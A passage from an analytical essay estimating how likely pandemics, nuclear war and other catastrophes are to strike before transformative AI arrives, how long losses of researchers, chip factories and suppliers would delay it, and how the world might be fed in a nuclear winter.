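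Most pandemics above the 1% threshold would cause only a short setback. Clancy assumes that pandemics killing between 1% and 10% of humanity kill 2% on average, the same share as the imaginary 2029 influenza that delayed AI by four years. Superforecasters think a pandemic that kills 10% of humanity by 2100 is about a quarter as likely as one that kills 1%.

Forecasts for natural pandemics are much lower than the historical rate implies. Williams reports that tournament teams most often put the historical rate of pandemics above the 1% threshold at 0.3% to 0.35% a year. At that rate, the chance of one by 2100 would be 20% to 24%, but superforecasters gave only 3.6%, mainly because of vaccines, antibiotics and disease surveillance. One team added that many of the worst past epidemics struck people with no immunity, as smallpox did in the Americas, and that in today's connected world only a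 new pathogen could strike people without immunity everywhere. However, air travel spreads a new disease faster than ships did.

### Whether AI makes engineered pandemics more likely

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts gave a median estimate of a 0.3% chance in 2028 of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. Their median estimate rose to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a written test about troubleshooting experiments. Most of the experts did not expect AI to do this until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025.

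A randomised trial published in 2026 tested whether this kind of knowledge helps beginners in a real laboratory. The nonprofit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three basic tasks of the kind needed to reconstruct a virus. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use AI models from mid-2025, some without their usual biological safeguards. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?* that 5.2% of the group with AI completed all three tasks, compared with 6.6% of the group without it.

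The difference was not statistically significant. With groups of equal size, these percentages correspond to about four successes in one group and five in the other. The trial is good evidence that the models of 2025 did not turn most beginners into competent virologists, but with so few successes it could easily have missed a modest benefit. It also did not test whether AI helps people who already have laboratory training.

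Before the results came out, 77 forecasters predicted success rates of 27% with AI and 12% without it. After learning the results, those who answered again lowered their median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%. They said a later trial in which AI made beginners five times as successful would raise their estimate to 0.7%. They expected slow progress, predicting that 11% of the AI group would succeed if the trial were repeated in 2030. Forecasters have underestimated AI on biology tests before, so the 11% prediction may be too low.

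The baseline in this survey was still 0.3%, although AI had passed the test that experts had said would raise the risk to 1.5%. Some of the forecasters were different, but the comparison suggests that such conditional forecasts are poor predictors of what people will think once the condition is met.

*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, considers only attackers working alone. It estimates that the yearly chance of an epidemic from such an attack might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, adding 12,000 expected deaths a year, if AI helped with planning and let another 10% of science and engineering graduates make pathogens as complex as influenza. Dividing the added deaths by the increase in probability gives an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic, or less than 0.02% of humanity. An epidemic of that size would probably delay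 AI by less than a year.

A rise in small attacks therefore does not imply an equal rise in setbacks. AI makes a setback more likely if it helps a skilled group make a pathogen far deadlier than anything in nature. Safeguards could reduce the danger. In the earlier survey, the median risk was 1.25% if AI had enabled half of non-experts to make influenza, but 0.4% if AI companies also made their safeguards hard to bypass and the law required synthetic DNA sellers to check customers and orders.

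### Whether AI progress makes war more likely

Owen Cotton-Barratt argues in *AI takeoff and nuclear war* that the approach of transformative AI would make nuclear war more likely. If AI automates research, military technology will improve much faster, and some of the conditions that keep the peace today may disappear. If he is right, it would be wrong to assume that the risk of nuclear war is constant.

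The most important of these is the ability to strike back. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, credit it with preventing total war between the United States and the Soviet Union, since each side could expect to be destroyed if it attacked. If AI helped one country find the other's submarines and mobile missiles, the threat of retaliation might no longer work. A country that expected to lose its deterrent soon might go to war while it still had one. Cotton-Barratt expects that the two sides might fail to reach a peaceful deal even if it would benefit both, because they cannot trust each other's promises, misjudge each other's strength, or have irrational or overly proud leaders.

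The case against this is that a first strike would still be extremely risky. *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence* argues that even if an attack destroyed 95% of Russia's or China's arsenal, the surviving weapons could do the United States enormous harm. Five percent of the old treaty limit of 1,550 warheads is about 78. Some states can also retaliate after losing their command networks. The United States did not use its nuclear monopoly after 1945 to conquer the world.

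This is a strong argument that the leading country is unlikely to attack out of confidence. It is a weaker argument that the country falling behind won't attack out of desperation, because its leaders would compare the gamble with the prospect of permanent defeat rather than with peace. They might also begin with sabotage or a conventional strike on data centres, which could escalate to nuclear war without anyone having chosen it. Winter-Levy and Lalwani themselves think very fast AI progress deserves more scrutiny, so the two sides disagree least about the case that matters most here.

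### The race between a setback and AI

Let h be the hazard rate for setbacks, and a the hazard rate for the arrival of transformative AI. If both stay constant, the chance that a setback comes first is

h / (h + a).

The mean wait for AI is 1/a years, so a is about 8.3% if the mean wait is 12 years and 2% if it is 50 years.

| Mean wait for AI | h = 0.05% | h = 0.2% | h = 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
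| 5 years | 0.2% | 1.0% | 2.4% |
| 12 years | 0.6% | 2.3% | 5.7% |
| 50 years | 2.4% | 9.1% | 20% |

The middle value of h is only illustrative. It falls between the tournament specialists' rate for nuclear and biological catastrophes that kill a tenth of humanity (0.16%) and the 2024 experts' rate for nuclear wars that kill 10 million people (0.25%). The 2023 derailment forecast implied a much higher rate for severe wars, 2.5% a year, because it counted conventional wars over Taiwan.

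When the annual probability h is small, the probability of a catastrophe before transformative AI is close to h multiplied by the mean wait. For a mean wait of 12 years and an h of 0.2%, this approximation gives 2.4%, compared with an exact figure of 2.3%. The mean wait therefore matters more than the exact shape of the forecast, and a small chance of a very long wait can raise the mean a lot.

Ord's forecast, for example, has a median of only 12 years but gives a 10% chance that transformative AI takes more than a century. Spreading his probabilities evenly on a logarithmic scale between the points he gives, and counting only the next hundred years, gives an average of nearly 30 years without transformative AI. With h at 0.2%, the chance that a setback comes first is then about 5.5%. About nine tenths of that chance comes from the half of his forecast in which transformative AI takes longer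 than 12 years.

If Cotton-Barratt is right, part of the risk does not shrink as timelines get shorter. Suppose the approach of transformative AI raises h by one percentage point for the last three years. This adds roughly three percentage points to the chance of a severe catastrophe before transformative AI, however long the wait is. The chance rises from 2.3% to about 5% for a mean wait of 12 years, and from 9.1% to about 12% for a mean wait of 50 years. These extra catastrophes would happen when transformative AI was nearly finished, so most of the delay would come from rebuilding.

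### Setbacks among the worlds where AI is late

A setback is more likely to have occurred if AI is late. Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI misses some deadline for technical, economic or political reasons, and a further 2% chance that it misses the deadline only because of a setback. Then there is a 22% chance that AI is late, and if it is, the chance that a setback was the cause is 2/22, or about 9%.

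Some worlds in which AI would have been late anyway also have a setback before it arrives. If the mean wait for AI in those worlds is 50 years, a setback comes first in about 9% of them, which adds another 1.8% of all worlds to those with a setback. About 17% of the late worlds then contain a setback, nearly twice the share in which a setback made AI miss the deadline. The larger figure is the relevant one for planning how to help survivors, who need food and tools whether or not AI would have been late without the setback.

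All of these inputs are illustrative, and h is the least certain. Survey respondents estimated how many people a catastrophe would kill, not how long it would delay AI. A war that destroyed East Asia's chip factories but killed only 1% of humanity would fall below the tournament's threshold. Forecasters could help by estimating the chance of a catastrophe that stops the production of advanced chips for at least ten years. If the same forecasters also estimated the chances of several death tolls, inconsistencies like the one in the superforecasters' nuclear estimates would be easier to find.

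Surveys of flammable material in likely target cities, and large test fires, could narrow the range of soot estimates. Repeating the laboratory trial with current AI models and several times as many people could detect smaller effects, and including a separate group of trained biologists would show whether AI helps the people most able to cause a pandemic. Evidence about how AI affects war will be harder to get, but forecasters could at least estimate the yearly risk of nuclear war both with and without the assumption that AI has automated most research by 2030.

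## How long the loss of people, chips and factories would hold AI back

How long a catastrophe delays AI depends more on which of AI's inputs takes longest to replace than on the death toll. That input would probably be researchers and skilled workers after a severe pandemic, and the chip industry after a nuclear war, because a new chip factory needs machines and materials from hundreds of other companies, and the war may have destroyed some of those companies too.

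Economists have measured how science and cities recovered from several wars and accidents. Most of the places they studied recovered from physical damage within about twenty years, but they had help from the rest of the world, which was still intact.

### Researchers and their laboratories

The Nazi government dismissed Jewish scientists and political opponents from universities in the 1930s, and Allied bombs later wrecked many university buildings. Both losses varied widely between departments, so Waldinger (2016), in *Bombs, brains, and science*, could compare their effects. Losing 10% of its scientists lowered a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations (a measure of how much output normally varies), and output stayed lower in the long run. Losing 10% of its buildings and equipment lowered output by 0.05 standard deviations, and the department later recovered.

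If AI research works the same way, killing a tenth of the researchers would do more harm than destroying a tenth of the laboratories. But many of the dismissed scientists kept working in other countries, so the figures measure the harm to their old departments, not to science as a whole. Part of that harm also arose because departments that lose their best people lose good recruits to rivals. A pandemic that killed a tenth of the staff in every department would not put any of them at this disadvantage.

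Equipment also matters more now than it did in the 1930s. In *The Returns to Physical Capital in Knowledge Production*, Baruffaldi and Gaessler (2026) studied about a hundred fires, malfunctions, natural disasters and other mishaps that caused no human casualties at research institutions in Europe and North America. They matched 244 laboratory heads who had lost equipment or materials with 244 similar scientists elsewhere. On average, the affected scientists published 16% fewer papers afterwards, and their output showed no sign of recovery twenty years later.

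The lasting harm came from losing specialised things that the scientists had made or collected themselves. A fire at the University of California, Santa Cruz, in 2002 destroyed genetic strains that had taken 14 years to develop, and one of the scientists thought replacing them could take another 14. Scientists who lost only equipment they could buy again recovered after about two years. Some who had lost very old equipment became more productive, presumably because the replacements were better.

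Any company with enough money can replace its AI chips, but only while somebody is making them. If a war destroyed the chip factories, nobody could replace the lost chips, or the surviving ones when they failed, and an estimate of two years for recovery would be far too optimistic.

Early evidence from Ukraine fits Waldinger's results better. Ganguli and Waldinger, in *War and Science in Ukraine*, found that Ukrainian scientists published about 10% fewer papers after the Russian invasion, although the war had damaged 22% of the top universities. The loss of scientists and of foreign collaborators seems to explain most of the fall, and the physical damage has so far mattered little. However, Ukrainian scientists could turn to universities abroad for help, and about 5% of the most prolific were already publishing with a foreign affiliation.

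AI research could probably recover within a few years from losing a few per cent of its people. Companies already recruit physicists, mathematicians and programmers who learn the field on the job, and a pandemic that killed 2% of humanity would leave most of these people alive. None of the studies helps much in estimating recovery from a catastrophe that killed half of the researchers, or all of those at the few companies that know how to build the best systems.

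### Scientists cut off from one another

A war can slow research by cutting scientists off from their colleagues abroad, even if it doesn't kill them. When the First World War began, scientists in Britain, France and later the United States lost contact with their colleagues in Germany and Austria-Hungary. Foreign journals arrived very late, organisers cancelled international conferences, and Allied scientists continued a boycott after the war. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018) measured the effect in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, using lists of the world's university scientists and the contents of 160 leading journals.

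The share of citations that went to recent research from the other side fell by about 85%. Citations to the other side's pre-war research didn't fall disproportionately, which suggests that scientists stopped citing the new work because they hadn't seen it, rather than for political reasons. The researchers then compared fields that had relied on the best foreign research, such as American biochemistry, with fields that had relied on research at home, such as American biology. The biochemists' output fell by about 30% compared with the biologists'. Scientists who had relied on the top 1% of research lost at least twice as much output as those who had relied on the top 3% or 5%.

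This comparison measures only the harm from lost contact. It leaves out any harm the war did equally to biochemists and biologists, so a war's total effect on science could be much larger than 30%.

AI research might suffer less from a break in contact, because the leading companies already keep many of their methods secret. But this secrecy also means that if a nuclear war killed the companies' staff, those methods might be lost to everyone. German biochemists still had their knowledge in 1914, even if Americans could no longer read about it.

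COVID-19 was a mild case of a pandemic that keeps researchers at home but leaves their equipment intact. Mathematicians, statisticians, economists and computer scientists reported the smallest falls in research time, and chemists and biochemists the largest, according to *Using Scientific Articles on COVID-19 to Introduce the Nature of Scientific Knowledge*. Researchers who can work on a remote computer lose less research time when their building closes.

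*Potentially long-lasting effects of the pandemic on scientists* compared surveys of senior scientists in the United States and Europe from April 2020 and January 2021. By the second survey, most of the lost research time had come back, but scientists in every field were starting fewer new projects. A drop like that appears in publications only years later.

COVID-19 killed well under 1% of the world's population, mostly people past working age, and rich countries kept their power, food and internet connections throughout. We can therefore learn little from it about a pandemic that kills a tenth of the people who run power stations and chip factories.

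### Bombed cities

The typical Japanese city regained its former share of the country's population within 15 years of the end of the Second World War, according to Davis and Weinstein's *Bones, Bombs, and Break Points*. They compared the growth of 303 cities between 1940 and 1947 with their growth afterwards, and used the numbers of deaths and destroyed buildings to isolate the effect of the bombing. After adjusting for how fast each city had been growing beforehand, they found that the typical city had made up about three quarters of the loss by 1960 and all of it by 1965.

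Even Hiroshima and Nagasaki returned to their pre-war growth trends, although the atomic bombs immediately killed at least 20.8% of Hiroshima's people and 8.5% of Nagasaki's. In a later study of 114 cities and eight manufacturing industries, Davis and Weinstein found that cities typically regained even the industries they had specialised in before the war.

Government money explains little of this. The populations of the cities with the heaviest destruction grew by between 55% and 96% from 1947 to 1960, and reconstruction spending accounted for less than one percentage point of that growth. People and companies moved back mostly because the old places still suited them.

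However, the study compares each city with the rest of Japan, so it would have found no lasting damage even if bombing had permanently halved the population of every city. Deaths averaged only 1% of the population in the cities that had any, so most of the missing people had fled and could come home. Hiroshima recovered its old layout within five years, but *The Economic Dynamics of City Structure* points out that the bomb had destroyed the centre but spared the outskirts.

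Recovery also depended on the economic and political system after the war. Bombs had hit both halves of Germany, but West German cities recovered in much the same way as Japanese ones and East German cities developed differently, according to Broadstreet's *Legacies of Wartime Destruction*. After 1945, West Germany had a market economy that traded with the United States and western Europe, while East Germany had central planning and Soviet control.

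Unlike a Japanese textile mill in 1950, an advanced chip factory also can't get by with machines that a good workshop could repair.

### Why advanced chip-making is hard to restart

Making an advanced chip takes something like a thousand steps and about three months. Engineers deposit thin layers of material on a disc of silicon, called a wafer, print patterns on them with light, and etch away what they do not need. Small errors accumulate over this many steps. If each of a thousand steps succeeds 99.9% of the time, about 37% of the chips work at the end, but at 99% only about one in 23,000 does. This calculation is crude because real errors are not independent, but it shows why a factory can have the right machines and still produce almost no working chips.

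Engineers raise the success rate by running the line for months, finding out which steps fail and adjusting them. Much of what they learn is specific to one factory and isn't in textbooks, so survivors who inherited an intact factory without its staff would have to learn it again.

The equipment is hard to replace because so few companies make it. ASML depends on a single German company for the mirrors inside its most advanced chip-printing machines. Japanese companies supply most of the light-sensitive chemicals, and two of the three main makers of the memory used with AI chips are South Korean. These companies also depend on one another. Chipmaking machines contain chips, and their makers cannot survive for long if every factory that buys the machines has closed.

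Progress depends on how soon the slowest essential supplier recovers. Suppose chip-making needs ten suppliers and each has an 80% chance of working again within five years. If their chances are independent, the chance that all ten are working by then is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%.

Two recent cases give an idea of how long it takes to repair or build a chip factory. In March 2021 a fire damaged a factory in Naka, Japan, where Renesas made chips for cars. With much help from suppliers and customers, the company restarted production in about a month and was back to normal in about three. TSMC announced a new factory in Arizona in 2020 and began full production there at the end of 2024. It already had the money and the designs, but it still had to bring in experienced technicians from Taiwan.

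Export controls have kept ASML's most advanced chipmaking machines out of China since 2019. Chinese companies have found ways to make fairly advanced chips with older machines, which is a good sign for survivors left with similar equipment. But they have spent years trying to build a substitute for ASML's best machines, even though China has enormous funds, a huge pool of engineers and an intact economy.

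Replacing one damaged factory might take months. Replacing most of the world's advanced factories might take about five years if the suppliers survive, but fifteen years or more seems likely if the suppliers are gone too.

### Electricity, helium and investment during the Iran war

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in February 2026 caused a smaller disruption. It mostly closed the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf, cutting off about 20% of the world's liquefied natural gas and about a third of its helium, which chip factories use to cool wafers. Gas prices in Europe and Asia rose by about 70%. Taiwan, Japan and South Korea, the most important chip-making countries, were exposed to the gas disruption because they get 30% to 40% of their electricity from gas.

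Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026), written in April during a shaky ceasefire, nevertheless predicted that even many more months of closure would do little harm to AI, because chip-makers could afford to outbid other customers. TSMC used about 8% of Taiwan's electricity in 2024, but this cost it about $3 billion, less than 3% of its revenue. The price of power would have to rise well over tenfold to threaten its factories. Experts expected chip-makers to outbid other users for helium too, and South Korea said it had enough in reserve to last through June.

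Existing data centres are in a similar position. Electricity for one H100, an Nvidia AI chip, costs about $1,000 a year at American prices, and the owner can rent the chip out for more than $15,000 a year. Planned data centres are more vulnerable, because an energy shortage that raised total costs by 10% to 20% could lead companies to cancel some of them.

Epoch AI was more worried about investment. Governments and funds in the Gulf had reportedly committed up to $300 billion to AI in total, and they would have less to spend if they could not export oil. But their investments come to tens of billions of dollars a year, whereas worldwide capital spending on AI may soon exceed $1 trillion a year.

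Chip factories can outbid other customers for fuel only while markets function. In a nuclear winter, governments would ration fuel to keep people warm and fed, and a chip factory would not be entitled to any just because it could pay more. The war in Iran also left the factories in Taiwan and South Korea undamaged. Epoch's reasoning is persuasive for regional wars that interrupt supplies, but Epoch itself acknowledges that a dramatic escalation could change its conclusion.

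Lack of money would be less of an obstacle than it first appears. A trillion dollars is about 1% of world output. If a catastrophe halved output and survivors spent 0.1% of what remained on AI, a tenth of today's share, they would still spend about $50 billion a year. That would meet Amodei's minimum of tens of billions of dollars for AI smarter than almost all humans, provided chips were still for sale.

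A depression could still delay AI if investors became too cautious to fund it. Companies are paying for data centres now because they expect large profits later, and governments might not replace that funding unless they thought AI was vital to security.

### How delay grows with the capacity lost

Losing most of the existing chips would delay AI less than one might expect while factories continued to produce new ones. Suppose a country's computing capacity would normally double every year. A catastrophe destroys a fraction f of its chips, and production afterwards runs at a fraction k of what companies had planned. If the capacity before the catastrophe is 1, capacity after t years is

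(1 − f) + k(2ᵗ − 1).

If transformative AI needs L times the old capacity, the delay in years is

log₂(1 + (L − 1 + f)/k) − log₂ L.

The table below applies this formula to losses of 90%.

| Capacity AI needs | 90% of existing chips lost | 90% of new production lost | Both lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times the old level | 0.8 years | 1.3 years | 3.3 years |
| 10 times the old level | 0.1 years | 3.2 years | 3.3 years |

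If transformative AI is far off, most of the chips it needs do not exist yet, so losing today's chips would hardly delay it, while losing chip production would delay it much more. If it is close, companies already have most of the chips they need, and the delay would be long only if they lost both those chips and the means of replacing them.

A much more detailed published model of the United States and China shows the same pattern. It includes forecasts of chip supply and of how computing speeds up software research. A one-time loss of half to nine tenths of a country's AI chips barely changed when it reached superintelligence. Losing chip production had a peak effect nearly ten times as large, though the effect shrank as superintelligence got closer. Continuing losses caused the longest delays. The model suggests delays of roughly one to five years, and no more than three if the loss happens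 in the last year before superintelligence.

Governments could shorten these delays further by giving most of the surviving chips to the leading AI project. In the model, this cancels nearly all of the delay from losing both chips and production.

The results are best treated as a lower limit on the delay a nuclear war would cause. The model removes only computing capacity, so the country keeps its researchers, power stations, harvests and money. It also assumes that the country keeps building data centres at the planned rate, whatever the cost, which a country that had lost its largest cities probably would not do. If chip production stopped completely, even a determined country would be delayed by at least the time needed to restart it, unless the surviving chips were enough.

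### If the catastrophe struck the AI of late 2026

Survivors of a catastrophe today would know that deep learning works, and they might also have trained models. Companies have released the weights of some strong models as files that anyone can download and copy. If the files survived, nobody would have to train those models again.

Running a model takes far less hardware than training one, so a country with a single working data centre could let thousands of engineers consult a model while they repaired power lines or worked out how to use an old chip-making machine. Hardware and electricity might then be the main constraints, and AI could shorten the wait for both.

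Survivors might even finish building transformative AI without making any new chips. Suppose 1% of the chips survive and a tenth of those fail each year, but better methods halve the computing needed for a given result every year. After about 8 years, the survivors could do as much with their chips as the old world could with all of its chips. If better methods took four years to halve the computing needed, catching up would take about 68 years. Nearly every surviving chip would have failed long before then, so the survivors would need to build a new chip industry first.

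The slower rate is more likely. Researchers find better methods by running experiments, which also need chips, and the survivors would have few chips and perhaps few experienced researchers. AI models could do part of the research, but running them would leave fewer chips for experiments. Hospitals, farms and armies would want chips too.

Other factors could slow the recovery. The strongest models belong to a few companies that guard the weights closely, so survivors elsewhere might have only weaker ones. Models learn mainly from text, which leaves out much of what chip engineers know. A model can suggest why a machine is producing faulty chips, but people still have to obtain pure chemicals and align its mirrors.

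The amount of hardware transformative AI needs could matter more than all of this. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) thought that making enough chips for AGI, which they defined strictly, would be easy if it took about 100,000 wafers and nearly impossible by 2043 if it took about a billion. A single medium-sized factory can process 100,000 wafers in a few months. Survivors who rebuilt one such factory might be close to transformative AI if the low figure is right, but would still need a global industry if the high figure is right.

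### A range for each severity

The ranges below are judgements rather than measurements. They assume that transformative AI was about ten years away when the catastrophe happened.

| Setback | What takes longest to replace | Likely delay |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemic like that of 1918, or limited war | Staff, investment, or chip factories whose suppliers survive | 1 to 8 years |
| Nuclear war that spares some industrial countries | The suppliers of chip factories | 10 to 60 years |
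| Loss of industry everywhere | Population and almost every industry | 150 to 1,000 years, possibly far longer |

A pandemic that killed 2% of humanity might interrupt work for one to three years. If ten years of work remained and research then ran at 80% of its old pace, that work would take two and a half years longer, for a total delay of up to five and a half years. A war that destroyed most of the world's advanced chip factories and little else could take up to eight years to recover from, about five to build new factories and the rest to bring them up to full output.

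After a large nuclear war, the surviving countries might spend 5 years dealing with hunger. They might then need 5 to 10 years to get older kinds of chip factory running, another 10 to 30 to work up to chips like today's, and up to 15 to finish the AI research. The total is 20 to 60 years. The range in the table starts at 10 because survivors might finish the AI research on salvaged chips.

If industry disappeared everywhere, it might be a long time before the population was large enough to support a chip industry. Fifty million survivors would take about 150 years to grow to a billion at 2% a year, and about 300 years at 1%. Today's AI would make little difference, because the last chips would fail generations before anyone could use them to design new ones.

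If transformative AI were only two years away, the estimated delay from a pandemic would shrink to perhaps one to four years. The estimated delay from a nuclear war would shrink much less unless a large stock of chips survived, because even two years of remaining work would require hardware.

Some of these judgements could be tested cheaply. Chip-makers' production figures since April 2026 would show whether Epoch was right about gas and helium. An AI company could give a group of researchers 1% of its usual computing capacity for two years and record how quickly their methods improved, which would help to decide between the estimates of 8 and 68 years.

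Engineers could also try to restart a disused chip factory from the 1990s without buying parts or calling the original suppliers. If only half of them could consult a current AI model, comparing the two groups would show how much today's AI would help survivors. A restart within a year or two would make the lower half of the 10-to-60-year range more plausible. If neither group could produce working chips after five years, the delay might be longer than 60 years.

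## Food supplies and refuges

The estimate that AI development would resume 20 to 60 years after a large nuclear war includes five years for dealing with hunger. It assumes that some countries would keep their governments, engineers and power stations through those years. If those countries could not feed their people, workers would leave the power stations to look for food, and the delay could last centuries rather than decades.

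A severe nuclear winter might cut world crop production by 85% or 90%, and no living farmer or official has dealt with a food shortage on that scale. Jehn, Mulhall and colleagues found in *The Largest Crop Production Shocks* (2026) that world production rarely fell by more than 5% in any year between 1961 and 2023.

### The first year

World food stocks alone would feed everyone for about six months, according to *Resilient foods for preventing global famine* (García Martínez, Behr and colleagues, 2025), a review led by the research organisation Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED). If harvests met only 15% of people's needs from the start, the stocks would last about seven months. Harvests would actually fall more slowly, because the cold would be worst two to three years after the war, but survivors would still have little time to find other food.

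The quickest remedy is to stop feeding crops to animals. Livestock eat 36% of the calories in the world's crops, and another 9% go to biofuels and other uses. Chickens return about one calorie for every eight they eat, and cattle less than one for every 30. Giving all crops to people would raise the calories available by about 70%. American biofuel producers alone used enough corn in 2022 to feed 600 million people. Many governments require fuel companies to use a fixed volume of biofuel, however bad the harvest is. A clause suspending this rule when food prices soar would create a food reserve with no storage costs.

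High prices would also make people waste less food. García Martínez and colleagues cite an estimate that tripling prices would cut waste from 24–29% to about 6–10%. With rationing, careful use of stocks, less waste and no crops used for animal feed or fuel, the world could meet 51% of its calorie needs in the worst nuclear winter that researchers usually model, in which 150 million tonnes of soot reach the stratosphere. The rest would have to come from new sources.

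### Resilient foods

Resilient foods are ones that people can still produce at scale when sunlight, trade or industry fails. Five have received most of the attention.

| Food | Estimated output | Speed | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seaweed | Equivalent of 45% of human food demand | 9 to 14 months | Building farms and making rope |
| Relocated cool-weather crops | Double what current planting patterns would yield | From the next planting season | Seed, and farmers who know the crops |
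| Sugar from plant fibre | Up to 100% of calories, if it used all harvested wood and crop residues | Depends on how fast engineers can convert paper mills | Untried conversions |
| Single-cell protein | Enough protein for everyone | A few years | Building the plants |
| Greenhouse crops | About 30% of food needs | After the first year | Making enough plastic film |

Seaweed grows on ropes strung between buoys, and farmers in East Asia have cultivated it for centuries. In the simulation in *Seaweed as a Resilient Food Solution After a Nuclear War* (2024), it still grew in tropical oceans, and grew better after a larger war because the cooling sea mixed more nutrients up from below. Seaweed contains a lot of iodine, so people could eat only a limited amount, and much of the crop would go to animals and fuel. García Martínez and colleagues report that farms could supply about a tenth of the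 world's calories at $0.50 per dry kilogram or less. That works out at roughly $0.43 for one person's daily calories.

Cool-weather crops such as potatoes and rapeseed could replace tropical ones near the equator, where most farmland would stay free of frost in the growing season. Blouin, Rivers and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic crop relocation could substantially mitigate nuclear winter yield losses*, modelled six major crops under three amounts of soot. Without any change in planting, output fell by 23%, 53% and 85% in the worst year of each. Relocation could double output in the severest case, but that only raises it from 15% to 30% of normal, which is still a famine. Farmers would also need the right seed at once. Researchers at Penn State have proposed storing kits of fast-growing, cold-tolerant varieties, according to ScienceBlog's *What Happens to Our Food If the Bombs Drop?*

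*Crop yields under simulated nuclear winter* (Blouin, Abrams and colleagues, 2026) describes the first experiment to check such crop models by growing staple crops in the dim, cold conditions of a nuclear winter, simulated in growth chambers. In tropical conditions, wheat yielded 2.1 to 2.3 tonnes per hectare, about 60% of today's world average, and potatoes and canola (a type of rapeseed) also did well. In temperate conditions, the wheat stems collapsed under their own weight, though wheat in a brighter chamber stayed upright. The researchers could still pick the fallen grain by hand, but a combine harvester would miss much of it. Existing crop models leave out this kind of failure, so they may overestimate how much grain temperate countries could harvest. The samples were tiny, with three pots for each wheat treatment in the tropical chamber and single pots of potato and canola, so the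 experiment is better evidence that the models miss something than it is for any particular yield.

Factories could make food without farmland. Wood and straw are largely cellulose, which people can't digest but factories can break down into sugar. Paper mills already have much of the equipment. Enough sugar to supply one person's daily calories might cost $0.43 to $0.91. The table's figure of 100% is an upper limit, since survivors would also want wood for heating and building.

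Single-cell protein is a powder made from bacteria that feed on methane in tanks, and companies are already trying it in animal feed. It is expensive as a main food, at $1.65 to $2.81 a day, but a day's protein would cost $0.15 to $0.25. Greenhouses need only plastic sheeting on simple frames. Growers had more than 1.3 million hectares of them by 2019, but nobody has tried to build them nearly as fast as would be necessary, and the plastic would block some of the little sunlight left.

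### Trade decides who eats

*Food system adaptation and maintaining trade could mitigate global famine* (Rivers, Hinge and colleagues, 2024) reports the most hopeful result. It modelled the 150-million-tonne winter and found that the world could feed everyone if countries scaled up resilient foods quickly and kept trading. If food trade stopped completely, famine would affect 32% to 85% of people even with various resilient foods.

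The gap is so wide because the food would be in different places from the people who need it. Argentina grows crops with enough calories for about 600 million people, 13 times its population. In the worst nuclear winter, it could not feed its own people if it kept its meat and biofuel industries as they are. Without those industries, it could feed almost four times its population. Whether it would sell the surplus would depend on politics.

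Many countries would lose 50% to 100% of their food imports from falling yields alone, according to *Food Trade Disruption After Global Catastrophes* (Jehn, Gajewski et al., 2025), and export bans would make this worse. During the rice crisis of 2007–2008, several governments restricted exports to protect their own consumers, and prices rose sharply although the world was not short of rice. Poor countries are most exposed. *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios* (Asal, García Martínez et al., 2025) examines which cheap foods could prevent malnutrition there, but these foods help only if someone produces them locally or agrees to ship them.

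ALLFED's researchers admit most of this. In *Nuclear war, nuclear winter and the food system* (Jehn, 2026), written with input from the organisation, Florian Jehn says that it is physically possible to grow enough food for humanity in a nuclear winter with current technology. He thinks the main difficulty is maintaining trade and cooperation, and that researchers have hardly begun to study how either could survive a nuclear war. The models of Rivers and colleagues show that the world could avoid famine, but nobody has estimated how likely it is to do so. ALLFED's staff also wrote or co-wrote most of the studies of resilient foods, and few outsiders have checked them.

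Trade also matters for AI because Taiwan, Japan and South Korea import a large share of their food. If a war spared their chip factories but stopped grain shipments, the engineers who run the factories could starve.

### Losing power and industry without cooling

A nuclear weapon detonated high above the ground could produce an electromagnetic pulse that damages power grids over a wide area. A solar storm, a coordinated cyberattack, or a pandemic that kept workers at home could also stop industry without reducing sunlight. Crops would still grow, but without synthetic fertiliser, pesticides, powered irrigation and machinery. García Martínez and colleagues report estimated losses of 35% for rice, 37% for wheat, 41% for soybeans and 48% for corn.

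These losses are large but much smaller than those of a severe nuclear winter. If yields fell by 40% and people ate all the crops that now go to animals and fuel, the world would have about 102% of the calories it has now (0.6 × 1.7). The harder problem would be moving grain to cities without diesel or working ports. However, Jehn mentions losses of up to 70% from the lack of fertiliser and other inputs after a nuclear war, at which the same change of diet would provide only about half of today's calories. An extreme pandemic would reduce the number of people to feed, but it would also leave fewer people to harvest crops.

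Factories could not make food without electricity. Grazing animals, simple seaweed farms and small fishing boats would still provide food. Households could also press protein out of leaves, though this takes a lot of labour, the result tastes bitter, and some leaves are toxic.

The worst case is a nuclear war that brings both cold and the loss of industry. In *Cropland expansion in a nuclear winter with loss of industry*, Monteiro, Hinge and colleagues (2025) modelled a world where farmers plough with animals and grow winter wheat. They could cultivate over 700 million hectares of existing cropland and clear another 120 million, mostly in the tropics. Eventually they would grow enough wheat to meet 80% of the world's calorie needs. However, working animals would eat a quarter of the wheat, and without trade to share out the rest, people would get only 30% of the calories they needed. Some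 countries would still have more than enough.

### Hanson's case for refuges and Beckstead's doubts

Some researchers would prepare for worse cases by building refuges, places whose inhabitants are likely to survive a global catastrophe and help rebuild. The economist Robin Hanson made the best-known argument for them in *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction* (Hanson, 2007). He argued that a rich society depends on many kinds of equipment and skill that fit together, so a large disruption can reduce output far out of proportion to the damage. Chip factories, which depend on hundreds of suppliers, are an extreme example.

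Hanson also noted that the severity of many kinds of disaster seems to follow a power law, in which the chance of an event killing at least x people is proportional to x^−α. If α is 0.5, for example, disasters a hundred times larger are only ten times rarer, so they account for about ten times as much expected harm. When α is below 1, most of the expected harm comes from the largest events. Such an event might leave slightly too few survivors for humanity to continue, and a refuge could make up the shortfall.

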